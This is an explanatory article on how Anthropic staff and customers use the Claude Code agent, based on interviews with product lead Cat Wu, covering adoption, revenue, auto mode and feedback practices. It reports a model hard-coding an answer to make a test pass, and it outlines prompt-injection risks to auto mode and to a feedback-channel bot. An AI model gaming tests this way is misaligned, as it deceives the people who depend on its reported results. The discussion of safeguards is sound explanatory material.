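# Cat Wu on how Claude Code is used, inside Anthropic and outside it

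## Cat Wu, Claude Code and how the tool spread

Cat Wu is the product lead for Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. In a series of interviews in 2025, Wu described who uses the tool, what they use it for and how Anthropic's staff work with it. Boris Cherny, the engineer who wrote the first version, took part in several of them.

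Wu started out as a user. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from May 2025, Wu recalled having a lot of data to analyse at Anthropic and using the early tool to build small apps that displayed the aggregate statistics at once. Wu sent messages about the tool to Cherny, who eventually asked whether Wu wanted to just work on it. Cherny recalled that Wu's feedback was arriving while the team was looking for a product manager, and that Cherny told the manager in charge that Wu was the one to hire.

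That May, Wu described the job as involving "a pretty light touch". Engineers built the features they wanted in the tool, and Wu cleared legal, marketing and other obstacles. By October Wu was describing a broader role, telling Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, that Cherny set the technical direction while Wu handled pricing and packaging, helped decide which prototypes staff should try, and took features through to launch. Every's page for the conversation, *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), bills both guests as founding engineers, but Wu's account better fits "founding product manager", the title Orosz (2025) used in *How Claude Code is built*. Wu was still speaking for the team in July 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison published *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026).

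### What Claude Code does

Claude Code first appeared as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands to their computers. Cherny told Latent Space that this let it run commands and see every file in the current directory, which the web and desktop versions of Claude could not do at the time. Every reported that by October 2025 the team had also shipped it as an extension for code editors, a GitHub integration, and web and mobile versions. In the registration statement for its stock market listing, Anthropic listed the tool's work as planning, writing, editing, testing, debugging and committing code (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

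A typical task might begin when a programmer at an online shop learns that some customers are being charged twice for delivery. The programmer opens a terminal in the folder that holds the shop's code, starts Claude Code and types: "Some orders include the delivery charge twice. Find out why and fix it." At the start of the session, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, a text file in which the shop's developers have written instructions for the project, such as how to run its tests. It then searches for the code that calculates delivery charges. It can read files without approval, but before editing one it shows a permission prompt, which the programmer can accept or refuse. It may show another before running the tests.

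In early 2025 those prompts took up a lot of a user's attention. Wu told Willison that she read each one "extremely carefully" and often answered no because the model had failed to check some file. Within months of the first release, the team added a mode that accepts edits automatically, which users can switch to when they trust the tool with a task.

Once the tests pass, Claude Code can package the changes as a pull request, a proposal that someone reviews before the changes are merged into the shared codebase. At Anthropic in October 2025, Claude reviewed each pull request first and a human approved the merge, according to Every.

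For larger jobs, the main agent can start subagents, which are separate instances of Claude that each work on part of the task. Cherny's code review command starts several, including one that searches the project's history and another that looks for obvious bugs. Users can also add hooks, their own commands that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work. Cherny had seen people write a hook that runs the tests whenever the agent is about to stop and makes it continue working if any fail.

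Claude Code also has a non-interactive mode, in which a script starts it with a single instruction and no conversation follows. Nobody is present to answer permission prompts, so the user has to list the permitted actions in advance. Cherny recommended the mode to Latent Space's listeners mainly for jobs that only read files. Wu advised trying an instruction on one test, then on ten, before running it on a hundred thousand.

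### The interviews of 2025

Most of Wu's account comes from five conversations. In May, Wu and Cherny spoke with Alessio and Swyx, the hosts of the podcast *Latent Space*. Anthropic published a video the same year of Wu talking with a colleague, Alex Albert. On 14 September Wu was a guest on Peter Yang's podcast *Behind the Craft*. Gergely Orosz's article in *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers, followed on 23 September and draws on a meeting with Wu, Cherny and Sid Bidasaria, the second engineer on the project. Wu and Cherny also spoke with Shipper on Every's podcast *AI & I*, in an episode released on 29 October.

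It is easy to credit Wu with things that Cherny said in their joint interviews. Cherny told most of the story of the tool's invention and gave many of the tips on how to work with it, while Wu tended to speak about customers, launches, costs and staff habits. Both had a product to promote, and Wu is the manager responsible for Claude Code's success. The figures about Anthropic's staff are the company's own, usually given from memory and without a definition. They are as credible as other claims from a well-informed insider with a stake in the answer.

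### From Cherny's prototype to daily use at Anthropic

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and, as he told the journalist Casey Newton, went to a small group called the Labs team. He told Shipper that he wrote his first pull request by hand, and the colleague helping him settle in rejected it for that reason and told him to use Clide, an internal research tool that was his introduction to coding agents. Clide took about a minute to start and several more to do the job, and Cherny still had to correct the result, but he was astonished that it worked at all.

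Claude Code grew out of Cherny's attempts to learn Anthropic's public programming interface. He built a chat program in the terminal because that spared him from designing a visual interface, and used it for things like identifying the music he was listening to. Wu was meanwhile researching how AI agents use computers. Orosz reported that a conversation with Wu gave Cherny the idea of letting the program do more in the terminal than it could with AppleScript, Apple's language for automating a Mac. So Wu had some part in the tool's design before joining the team. Cherny said on Latent Space that once the program could use the terminal and write code, it suddenly became something he used every day.

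He gave it to the core team next, and was surprised that they used it daily too. Then it went to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. Orosz reported that the team had a version ready for colleagues in November 2024, and that about 20% of the engineering department used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Cherny remembered watching a chart of daily internal users that was "vertical, like, for days". Wu said the company put more people on the project because its researchers had come to depend on the tool, and supporting it was the team's only way to make them productive.

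People inside Anthropic debated whether to release Claude Code or keep it as an in-house advantage. The first public version came out in February 2025, which Willison recalled as a bullet point in the launch of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team had about ten engineers by July.

In September 2025 Orosz wrote that more than 80% of the Anthropic engineers who write code used Claude Code day to day. In October Wu told Shipper that "over 70 or 80%" of technical employees used it every day. Wu was plainly giving a rough estimate, and the two figures cover different groups, so they don't show that use declined. Technical employees presumably include people who write little code, and one would expect a lower share of them to use it. Both figures indicate that by that autumn a large majority of the people at Anthropic who might use Claude Code did so on an ordinary working day.

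There is little reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. Anthropic's staff pay nothing for the tool, work alongside the people who make it, and can complain to them directly in a feedback channel. Judging by Cherny's first pull request, some colleagues disapproved of writing code by hand before Claude Code existed. Anthropic also has a policy of encouraging staff to use its own products in their daily work, which the software industry calls dogfooding and Anthropic calls antfooding, after its employees' nickname, "ants". The enthusiasm can still be real, since people do drop free tools that waste their time, and reaching half the engineering department in five days is fast. But an engineer at a bank also has to keep to a budget and satisfy a security department.

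The daily-use figure is also out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic's staff were handing much of their routine work to Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels. Wu described it to Willison as "the evolution of Claude Code". Counting the people who open Claude Code each day would now leave out some of the work Claude does for them.

### Growth outside the company

Evidence about customers' use comes mostly from Anthropic's announcements to investors. On 2 September 2025, in *Anthropic raises $13B Series F at $183B post-money valuation*, Anthropic (2025) stated that Claude Code was generating over $500 million in run-rate revenue and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Orosz gave the same two numbers three weeks later, but this is probably not independent evidence. The growth is impressive, but it is measured from the month of Claude Code's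 general release, when any product's usage is low.

Anthropic released the next figures in February 2026, when it announced another round of funding. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, five times the September figure, and had more than doubled since the start of the year. Over the same six weeks or so, weekly active users had doubled and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Large organisations now brought in over half of the product's revenue. Claude Code's share of Anthropic's total run-rate revenue had grown from about a tenth in September to nearly 18%.

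That February figure appears to be the latest for Claude Code alone. The much larger sums in later reports cover the whole company. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) put its total run-rate revenue at more than $47 billion but did not give a separate figure for Claude Code. In a passage of the October 2026 registration statement that Rijo quoted, Anthropic wrote that customers had adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than Claude Code at the same stage.

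Claude Code's usage, user numbers and revenue can change independently. Cherny suggested to Latent Space that a programmer with a thousand small style errors to fix could start a thousand instances of Claude, one for each. That would add a thousand sessions but only one user. The effect on revenue would depend on the programmer. A customer who pays by the amount of text processed would get a large bill, a customer on a flat subscription might pay nothing extra, and an Anthropic employee would pay nothing, even though Cherny knew of colleagues whose automated jobs cost thousands of dollars a day. When Anthropic announced in September that usage had grown tenfold, it did not specify whether it was counting people, sessions or text, so the figure does not show how many programmers had taken up the tool.

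Wu put the average cost of Claude Code in May 2025 at about $6 a day for each active user. She conceded that this came out "a bit higher" over a month than Cursor, a rival code editor that Latent Space priced at $20 a month. That understates the difference, since someone who used Claude Code on twenty days of the month would spend about $120 at that rate. Cherny responded to the same concern by saying that engineers are expensive, and that a tool that makes one of them 50 or 70% more productive is worth far more than it costs. Whatever the actual gain, customers who were willing to pay several times the price of a popular rival must have found the tool useful.

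Run-rate revenue needs the most care of these measures. It is the revenue of a recent period, often a month, projected over a full year. A run rate of $500 million means that Claude Code was bringing in roughly $42 million a month at the time of the announcement. Customers had almost certainly not paid $500 million in total by then, because the product was only three months past its general release. The distinction is easy to lose, and the copy of the September announcement on the website of GIC, one of the investors, has "yearly revenue" where Anthropic wrote "run-rate revenue".

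The gap between run rate and actual revenue is wide at a company growing this fast. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $10 billion at the end of 2025. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, noted that the company's actual revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to the registration statement. Revenue in most months had been much lower than in December. The same must hold for Claude Code, whose run rate rose fivefold between September and February, so its actual revenue for 2025 was probably well below its run rate at the end of that year.

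## What engineers and non-engineers use it for

Customers may first use Claude Code to ask questions about existing code rather than to write new code. Wu told Latent Space that technology executives tended to download the tool and ask it a few questions about their company's codebase. When the answers made sense, they came to trust it. Some shipped a small feature, and many asked Anthropic how to roll the tool out to their staff. Wu's account covers only executives who contacted Anthropic, which those who got poor answers had little reason to do.

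Anthropic's own staff ask it the same sort of question. For its 2025 report *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, Anthropic interviewed power users in ten teams. The engineers behind features such as web search described Claude Code as their "first stop" for any task, because it identifies which files to look at. New data scientists use it instead of a catalogue of the company's data. Security engineers estimated that they could diagnose a production fault in about 5 minutes with Claude Code, compared with 10 to 15 minutes when scanning the code by hand.

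These savings are the interviewees' own estimates, and some are generous. The inference team said its research time fell by 80%, from an hour to between 10 and 20 minutes, but a drop to 20 minutes is a cut of 67%. Anthropic also chose people who already used the tool heavily, so the report includes nobody who tried it and stopped.

Claude Code can also look up how colleagues solved a problem before. Wu told Shipper that power users let it search their version control system, the record of every change to the code, for a similar feature that it can read and adapt. Others keep a record for this purpose. In May 2025 Wu mentioned users who had Claude write a logbook of its actions. Every reported that by October some Anthropic engineers had it write a diary entry after each task on what it had tried and what had failed, and ran separate agents to draw lessons from the entries. Wu worried that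 Claude would learn the wrong lesson, such as making every later button pink because someone once asked for a pink one.

Wu called internal tools "a really big use case". Someone who does a lot of routine operations work might want a page that grants access to a thousand email addresses at once, and that page doesn't need to look good as long as it works. Anthropic's staff build many of their dashboards with Streamlit, which turns a short Python program into a web page with charts. Wu said they had seen patterns in the charts that they would have missed in the raw data.

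Some of these tools are large. Anthropic's data scientists, who said they knew "very little JavaScript and TypeScript", had Claude write a 5,000-line TypeScript application to show how models were performing in training. They didn't need to understand the code, and an application like this requires little knowledge of the rest of the codebase. Delegating the job is sensible because a dashboard that crashes does little harm. A chart that plots the wrong numbers is more dangerous because it can look normal, and people who can't read the code could catch the error only by checking the chart against the data.

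### Several sessions at once

Many engineers run several Claude Code sessions at once, a habit known as "multi-Clauding". *Building and Prototyping with Claude Code*, an automatically generated summary of Wu's video with Albert, describes typical arrangements, such as keeping one session for questions while another edits files, or giving each session its own copy of the code so that their edits don't collide. According to the summary, Wu's team had expected only power users to do this and changed its plans when the habit proved common.

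Anthropic's data infrastructure team keeps Claude Code sessions open in different projects and returns to them hours or days later. Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, described a similar routine in Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify, with 5 to 10 terminal tabs open at a time. Anthropic presumably picked Spotify for the interview because it was an enthusiastic customer, so Gustavsson's routine doesn't show how most engineers work, at Spotify or elsewhere.

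A person who works this way has to move between the sessions and steer each one. Cherny described handing that job to Claude for code migrations. A migration moves a codebase from one underlying tool to another, which often means making similar changes in hundreds of places. The engineer tells the main agent to write a to-do list and start, say, ten subagents, which work through the items ten at a time. Cherny's examples were a switch from one testing framework to another and a new style rule that conventional software could not apply automatically. The switch between testing frameworks suits this method because an engineer can easily check the result by running the tests.

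### Running Claude Code on a whole test suite

Wu's most ambitious example came from customers with hundreds of thousands of tests, which are short programs that check whether part of the main code behaves as it should. In a collection that size, some tests check for behaviour the product no longer has. Others are "flaky", meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. Few companies would pay engineers to go through them all, so these customers used Claude Code to decide whether to update or retire each test and to find where the code needed better test coverage.

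Suppose a company wants to do this with 100,000 tests. An engineer writes one instruction telling Claude to read a test and the code it checks, repair the test if it is out of date, and recommend deleting it if it no longer serves a purpose. A script then starts Claude Code in non-interactive mode once for each test. Cherny advised approving specific commands, such as the one that shows what has changed, rather than the whole terminal. Here Claude would also need permission to edit files and run the test.

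The engineer starts small, as Wu advises, and revises the instruction until Claude handles one test reasonably. The engineer then tries ten tests and looks for what any failures have in common before moving on to larger batches.

Somebody has to read those early results, because a test can pass without the problem being solved. Wu said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model at the time, was very persistent but sometimes took a goal too literally. Cherny gave the example of asking the model to get a test to pass, which it did by hard-coding the answer. A script that only counted passes would record that as a success, and the company would end up with a test that checks nothing.

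Ten trials can also easily miss an occasional error. If the instruction fails on one test in twenty, ten trials have about a 60% chance of showing no problem, and a full run would then spoil some 5,000 tests. A batch of a hundred would almost certainly expose the fault, so increasing the number gradually after the first ten matters at least as much as running the first ten.

Scripted work of this kind has become routine at some companies. Anthropic noted in its *Q&A* with Ramp, which makes software for company spending, that automations at Ramp now start more agent sessions than people do.

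It also helps to explain why spending varies so much around the average of $6 a day that Wu gave in May 2025. A Latent Space host mentioned users who were surprised that a task had cost 20 cents. At that price, 100,000 tests would cost $20,000, more than the average user would spend in 3,000 days. Cherny said most people did nothing like the automated jobs that cost some colleagues thousands of dollars a day. Someone who spends $3,000 in a day spends as much as 500 average users. If Wu's average included even a few such people, the typical user spent less than $6 a day.

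By October, a growing number of Anthropic's staff were using over $1,000 of credits a month, commonly on migrations, Cherny said in *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025), Every's recording of the interview with Shipper. $1,000 a month is about $50 a working day, eight times the average in May. Some of these staff would surely use credits more carefully if they were paying for them.

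### Designers, analysts and finance staff

In the May interview, Cherny said that the Claude Code team's designer, who was not a programmer, was getting pull requests merged. Wu added that some of them were for the console, the website where developers manage their use of Anthropic's models. The designer was therefore changing another team's code in a product that customers rely on.

Cherny also recalled being surprised that a finance employee had managed to install Claude Code. The employee would save data as a CSV file, a plain-text form of a spreadsheet, feed it into Claude Code with a terminal command and ask questions about it. According to Anthropic's report on its teams, the data infrastructure team showed other finance staff how to describe a procedure in plain text, such as which dashboard to query and what to put in the resulting Excel file. Claude Code then carried out the procedure,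 asking for details like dates as it went.

The data scientist is a weaker example of a non-technical user. Every wrote that he "didn't speak code", but Cherny had told Latent Space in May that the team's data scientist was using Claude Code with queries for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and such queries are code. The terminal was new to him, but Cherny told Shipper that the data scientist was obviously very technical.

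Wu used the tool for market research, such as ranking companies by how many engineers they employed. By July 2026 she was also planning climbing trips with it. She told Willison that Claude looked for climbs at her group's level, with direct flights from everyone's home city and a short walk from the car.

Anthropic's growth marketing team consisted of one person without a technical background, who set up a process in which Claude Code read the results of hundreds of advertisements, picked out the weak ones and wrote replacements. One subagent wrote headlines of up to 30 characters and another wrote descriptions of up to 90. The process is close to what a programmer would build, and setting it up took more persistence than most marketing staff are likely to have.

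Another colleague in marketing had a harder start. She was writing about Claude Code and tried it to see what it was like. Wu told Shipper that this colleague had never used a terminal before and got about 30 permission prompts. A programmer can usually tell whether a command is harmless. Someone who can't must either refuse it and make no progress or approve it without understanding it, in which case the prompts provide no protection.

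The team responded by building versions with buttons. Wu pointed to the extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and Claude Code on the web, neither of which requires terminal commands. These make the tool easier to open, but people still have to explain what they want. Cherny said in May that the team had watched people of all levels use the tool, and that those who were good at prompting did well even if they weren't technical. With poor prompts, Claude tended to "go off the rails".

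### From permission prompts to auto mode

Programmers had also grown tired of the prompts. Wu told Latent Space that the team shipped auto-accept after many users said they trusted Claude to edit files and run tests while they did something else. Others complained that they went out for coffee and came back to find Claude still waiting for an answer. That complaint was one of the reasons the team added hooks.

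In May 2025, Cherny would turn on auto-accept while Claude wrote tests and let it keep going until the tests passed. He preferred to watch other edits, mainly because an early mistake is quicker to fix than ten minutes of work in the wrong direction. Terminal commands worried him more, since one bad command can delete everything on a computer.

Engineers on the Claude Code team told Anthropic's interviewers that they followed a similar rule of thumb. They used auto-accept for prototypes and features at the edges of the product, and followed Claude's work closely when it touched the core. The data scientists treated some tedious jobs "like a slot machine". They saved their work, left Claude alone for 30 minutes, and then either kept the result or started again. They found that starting again often worked better than correcting the result.

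Auto mode, which Anthropic's staff began using in January 2026 and the public in March, leaves most of these decisions to software. Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague on the Claude Code team, told Willison that a second model, a version of Claude Sonnet, checks each action against the conversation so far. This classifier should let Claude push code to GitHub if the user has asked for that, and block the push if the user has said not to. It also judges requests to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, the restricted environment where Claude runs commands.

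In July 2026 Wu told Willison that at Anthropic "almost every single person uses auto mode". About seventeen months earlier, she had been reading every prompt. Claude Code still had a special screen for approving file edits, largely because new users liked it, but Wu thought people on auto mode would not miss it.

Wu also argued that auto mode is safer than having a person check each action. Two of the main dangers are prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a web page or file it reads, and the theft of private data. Wu said the risks of both with auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". She said Anthropic had thousands of tests for auto mode and had fixed every problem found by the outsiders it hired to attack it, though she conceded that auto mode did not catch everything.

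This is plausible, since people pay little attention by the thirtieth prompt. But Wu gave no error rates for the classifier or for people, and Willison called her account of the fixes "a big claim". Wu promised to publish test results in the following weeks. Willison had mostly been running Claude Code with no permission checks, and felt guilty about it. Auto mode is an improvement for someone like him, even if it does worse than a careful reviewer.

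### What Anthropic found in its usage data

The interviews give little idea of how common each use is. *Anthropic Economic Index* (Anthropic, 2025) provides some figures, based on 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025. The initial sample was half Claude Code sessions and half conversations on the free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai chatbot. Anthropic kept only the chatbot conversations that involved coding and gave the two products equal weight. An automated tool sorted the conversations so that researchers could work from anonymised summaries. It classed a conversation as "automation" if Claude performed the task and "augmentation" if Claude helped the user do it.

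Automation accounted for 79% of conversations on Claude Code and 49% on the chatbot, but it often still involved the user. In 43.8% of Claude Code conversations, the user handed over a task and had little more to do with it. In another 35.8%, Claude did the work but the user kept returning with feedback, which might be just a pasted error message.

Questions about a codebase look less prominent here than in Wu's interviews. Augmentation, which includes conversations where the user mainly wants to learn something, made up only 21% of Claude Code use, so questions asked purely for understanding were at most about a fifth of the total. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a session that began with a question and ended with Claude rewriting a file would probably have counted as automation.

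Building user interface components was among the most common tasks, at 12% across the two products, and web and mobile apps made up another 8%. Some of this was probably internal dashboards, but the categories also include products for customers. Startup work accounted for 32.9% of Claude Code conversations. Anthropic put work for large companies at 13% in its summary and 23.8% in the body of the study, without explaining the difference. It called all the figures on project types preliminary because its tool had to infer the type from what people typed.

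The study has little bearing on the more unusual uses. It classified projects, not occupations, so it can't show how many users were designers or accountants. It also left out Claude Code sessions that ran through outside cloud providers, which may have excluded some of the companies with huge test suites. It covered only one week, a month before the tool's general release, when most users were probably early adopters.

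Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a longer and more recent period, with about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. PulseAugur's short summary of the research, *Anthropic's Claude Code shows growing value and broad user adoption*, reports that more than half of the sessions involved writing or repairing code and nearly 20% involved operating software. That leaves perhaps a quarter for everything else, which suggests that uses like Wu's market research were not isolated cases.

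In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This may be why the finance employee did well with a tool made for programmers, since someone who works with the figures every day knows what to ask and is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

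## How staff use and feedback shape the product

Wu told Latent Space in May 2025 that very little of the Claude Code roadmap came from above, and that people on the team mostly built what they wished the product had. They build these features with Claude Code and often show colleagues a rough working version instead of a document. Cherny used to write a long design document and think about a problem for some time before starting. By that May, he was asking Claude Code for three versions of a feature and trying them to see which he liked.

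The to-do list that Claude Code keeps during a long task went through many versions. Sid Bidasaria designed it to help the model keep track of changes with many steps, and built three or four prototypes. Cherny then made about 20 more in a day, he told Shipper.

Anthropic's employees try the prototype next, a practice the company calls antfooding. The test audience is large because 70 to 80% of technical staff were using Claude Code daily by October 2025. The technical publisher O'Reilly, in its account of a 2026 talk between Wu and the engineer Addy Osmani, reported that the team ships new versions to staff many times a day. Staff use the feature in their ordinary work and post their reactions in a Slack channel.

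Wu told Shipper that a post arrived in that channel about every five minutes, which would be 288 posts a day around the clock, or 120 over a ten-hour working day. In 2026 Wu told Osmani that posts came every 5 to 10 minutes, day and night, or 144 to 288 a day. Wu's rates are impressions, and some of the posts are presumably replies or praise, so the totals aren't a count of faults. But even 120 posts a day is a lot for a small team to read, and the team will probably notice before long if a feature annoys people.

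Wu said the reactions quickly show whether people like a feature, whether it has bugs, or whether the team should "unship" it. Many engineers watch the channel for problems with their own features and fix them without waiting for instructions. Withdrawing a feature is harder, because even an unpopular one has users. According to Every, the team removes a feature when it finds a simpler way to give people what they wanted.

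The team went through several versions of the control for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. At first, users turned it on by telling Claude to think. The team then found that people were triggering it by accident, because typing "don't think" also turned it on. It fixed that and added highlighting to show users when they had triggered the feature. Later it made the Tab key a switch for extended thinking and dropped most of the trigger words, but kept "ultrathink" for sentimental reasons.

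The team still writes some documents. In StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* (2026), a transcript of an April 2026 podcast episode, Wu told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that an ambiguous feature might get a one-page summary of its goals, and that projects needing months of infrastructure work still got a full requirements document. The team has had less success with long-range plans. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wrote in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that the team once drew up a six-month roadmap and found it out of date by the third month.

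### Hooks and auto-accept

The users who came back from coffee to find Claude still waiting wanted a message on Slack. The team didn't want to build that integration itself, so it built hooks. A user can write a hook that sends a Slack message or plays a sound, and the team doesn't have to maintain it.

People soon used hooks for more than notifications. *Building and Prototyping with Claude Code*, the summary of Wu's video with Alex Albert, gives the example of checking code automatically before each commit. Users had to write the command for each hook themselves, but the team later added plugins, which let people install hooks and other extensions that someone else has written.

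Auto-accept met a simpler request, from users who trusted Claude to edit files without asking. Cherny told Shipper that he and a colleague named Igor spent about a week building competing prototypes for how people would turn it on. They settled on Shift+Tab, which Wu thought felt "really nice". The team later used the same keys for plan mode, in which Claude sets out its approach before changing any code. Both settings control how much Claude does on its own, so a user who has learned one can guess how to reach the other.

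Wu and Cherny said both requests came from "users", who may have been customers, colleagues or both. They didn't say what staff thought of the prototypes, so the two cases are better evidence that the team listens to requests than that antfooding improved the result.

Some popular prototypes need more work before release. Many users wanted Claude to read web pages, and Wu said the team worked closely with Anthropic's lawyers to make this secure enough for large companies. The version they shipped opened an address only if the user had supplied it or it appeared on a page Claude had already fetched.

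### Latent demand

Cherny decides what to build next mainly by looking for what he calls latent demand. This means making a product open enough that people can "abuse" it for purposes its designers didn't intend, watching what they do, and building for that. He learned the method at Meta. He told Shipper that about 40% of posts in Facebook groups were offers to buy or sell before the company built Marketplace. Facebook Dating came from a similar observation, that 60% of profile views were between people of opposite genders who weren't friends.

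The clearest example at Anthropic is the software kit that lets developers build their own agents on the same base as Claude Code. Wu told Shipper that many thousands of companies were already using the kit when Anthropic renamed it from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK. Many had built things unrelated to programming, such as health assistants and financial analysis tools.

Users can also correct the product lead's assumptions. Wu told Willison that she hadn't understood the appeal of remote control, a feature that connects a phone or browser to a Claude Code session running on the user's own computer. She didn't need it because she started her own tasks from her phone and ran them in the cloud. After the release, many people told her that every night they plugged in their laptops, locked the screens and directed Claude from the couch.

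This method works less well for people who can't adapt a product to their own needs. The finance employee who managed to install Claude Code revealed a new kind of demand. The team could easily hear about the marketing colleague's trouble with some 30 permission prompts because she worked at the same company. If a customer gave up at the tenth prompt, the team would have little evidence of the problem beyond a short session.

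Wu told Shipper that a feature should need no introduction, a rule she credited Cherny with bringing to the team. Every quoted her as saying, "Everything should be so intuitive that you just drop in and it works." The rule affects names as well as controls, since programmers already know roughly what a hook or a plugin is, but an accountant probably doesn't.

The number of features makes the rule hard to keep. Even if each feature is easy to understand at first sight, a user may never come across many of them. By the time Wu spoke with Rachitsky, new features were arriving so often that users struggled to keep up, and Claude Code had a command, /powerup, to help teach users about them.

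### From daily use to model training

Some of the faults people report come from the model, and changes to the program around it can only partly fix them. Wu told Latent Space that most of Anthropic's researchers used Claude Code every day. They ran into the model's failures in their own work, which made those failures easier to target in training. Improvements made this way would also help customers who use Claude through other coding tools.

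In May 2025 Anthropic was trying to give Claude Sonnet 3.7 "a bit more common sense", as Wu put it, so that it would stop taking goals too literally. Cherny's example of the model hard-coding an answer to pass a test shows why daily use helps. Suppose a test checks that an addition function returns 5 when given 2 and 3. The model can pass it by writing a function that always returns 5. A grader that checks only the test result would mark this correct, and training on that grade would reward the trick. But a researcher who opens the file to keep working will see that the function is useless.

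Wu also described a failure that short tests would miss. When a conversation gets very long, Claude Code replaces earlier messages with a summary to make room. After a few rounds of this, the model might forget part of the user's original request. Someone who spends all afternoon on one task is much more likely to notice this than someone who tries the model for ten minutes.

Researchers then have to turn what they noticed into something they can measure, usually an eval, which is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring the results. Cherny told Shipper that evals helped both the people building the product and those training the model learn what the model could do. The tasks had to be hard, because all models look much the same on easy ones.

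By 2026 Anthropic had a more formal route for complaints about its models. In StationLM's transcript, Wu describes a group of product managers who collect customers' feedback and pass it to the researchers. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team also ranks complaints about Claude's behaviour and writes evals for them one by one. Users disliked it when Claude told them to go to sleep, or finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue.

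In these interviews, neither Wu nor Cherny traced a particular complaint to a change in a later model. Such cases very probably exist, since the researchers use the tool and have good reason to fix what irritates them. But models improve for many reasons, and the interviews don't show how much of the improvement came from staff use.

Better models also let the team remove things. In October 2025, Cherny told Shipper that he had just deleted about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) from the system prompt, which contains Claude Code's standing instructions to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't need them, although an earlier model had. By July 2026 the team had cut the prompt for its newest models by 80%. Wu had told Shipper that the team was happy to build things it might throw away in three months, and that it hoped to throw them away.

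### Automating the response

An Anthropic engineer named Jeremy connected a very early version of Claude Code to a Slack feedback channel, and it opened pull requests to fix the problems people posted. Cherny told Latent Space that he couldn't remember what share it fixed, but that it was high enough to make him believe in this way of working.

By October 2025, Claude was also sorting users' reports of problems with Claude Code. It identified duplicates, which helped a team that was struggling to keep up, and it usually proposed a first fix. Fung used to ask Claude each morning to summarise the customer feedback channels, and that summary is now automatic.

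In 2026 Wu told Osmani about a small bug she had introduced in how prompts and automatic suggestions worked together. By the time she got round to fixing it, a colleague's Claude had already done so. The colleague had scheduled a task in which Claude Code searched the feedback channel for posts that nobody had answered within 24 hours and opened a pull request for each. Wu learned of the fix when her own Claude found it.

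A task like this is useful because people overlook posts in a busy channel. It suits bugs, where the report describes what should have happened. It is a poor way to decide on new features, because users can want opposite things and, as Wu said in the same talk, the right feature is often different from the one they request. In May 2025, Wu had made a similar distinction for human engineers, saying that most of their quick fixes with Claude Code repaired something broken and that new features still had to meet a high standard.

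Automation also creates a security risk. Thariq Shihipar pointed out to Willison that a bot connected to a feedback channel reads whatever users post there, which exposes it to prompt injection. The risk is greater when the public can post than when only colleagues can.

### The retention rule

By July 2026, Anthropic had a numerical standard for releasing a feature. Wu told Willison that a feature had to reach a set number of active users inside the company and a set level of retention, which measures how many people keep using it. Wu said this gave every engineer a clear target and encouraged polish, since people abandon a feature that feels unfinished. The summary from the conference where they spoke notes that Wu did not give the thresholds (AI Engineer, 2026).

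Fast-growing use among staff had also helped persuade the team to release Claude Code itself. Retention is a better guide than the number of people who try a feature, because curious colleagues will try most things once. But it favours features that people need every day. A command that helps with large migrations might save a team a month of work and then sit unused for a year. Spending controls for a customer's administrators might have few users at Anthropic, where staff were using Claude Code free of charge in 2025.

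The rule is also hard to reconcile with Wu's goal in April 2026, which was for everyone on the team to be able to take an idea to release in under a week, and sometimes in a day. A day is too short to learn whether people will keep using something. At the time, Anthropic was releasing almost all features as "research previews", labeled as early versions that it might not support forever. The threshold may apply only to larger releases, or the team may have adopted it after April.

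### Faults that staff missed

Unlike many of the people they are testing for, Anthropic's staff are skilled, don't pay for Claude Code, and work largely in one company's codebase. An engineer there is unlikely to discover that a feature fails with an old programming language used at an insurance company, or that it uses more tokens than a small firm can afford.

Members of the Claude Code team have watched users of different levels of seniority and technical skill at work. They have also visited customers, and Cherny told Shipper about offices where everyone walked around with laptops open because Claude Code was still running. Wu said that when the team expands the tool to new places, it brings engineers into the conversations with customers. By 2026 the team was also giving unreleased features to some early customers, and Wu wanted their criticism, "the more brutal the better". These customers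 widen the range of codebases on which the features are tested, but companies that agree to try unfinished software are probably keener on it than most.

In spring 2026, customers complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse, while Anthropic struggled to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the problem to three separate product changes that had overlapped. Users' symptoms varied with when they used the tool and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026).

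Anthropic made the first change because some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, after internal tests found that medium gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The team made the setting easier to see and brought back "ultrathink", which it had evidently dropped after all, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Staff had measured the loss in quality but misjudged how much customers would mind.

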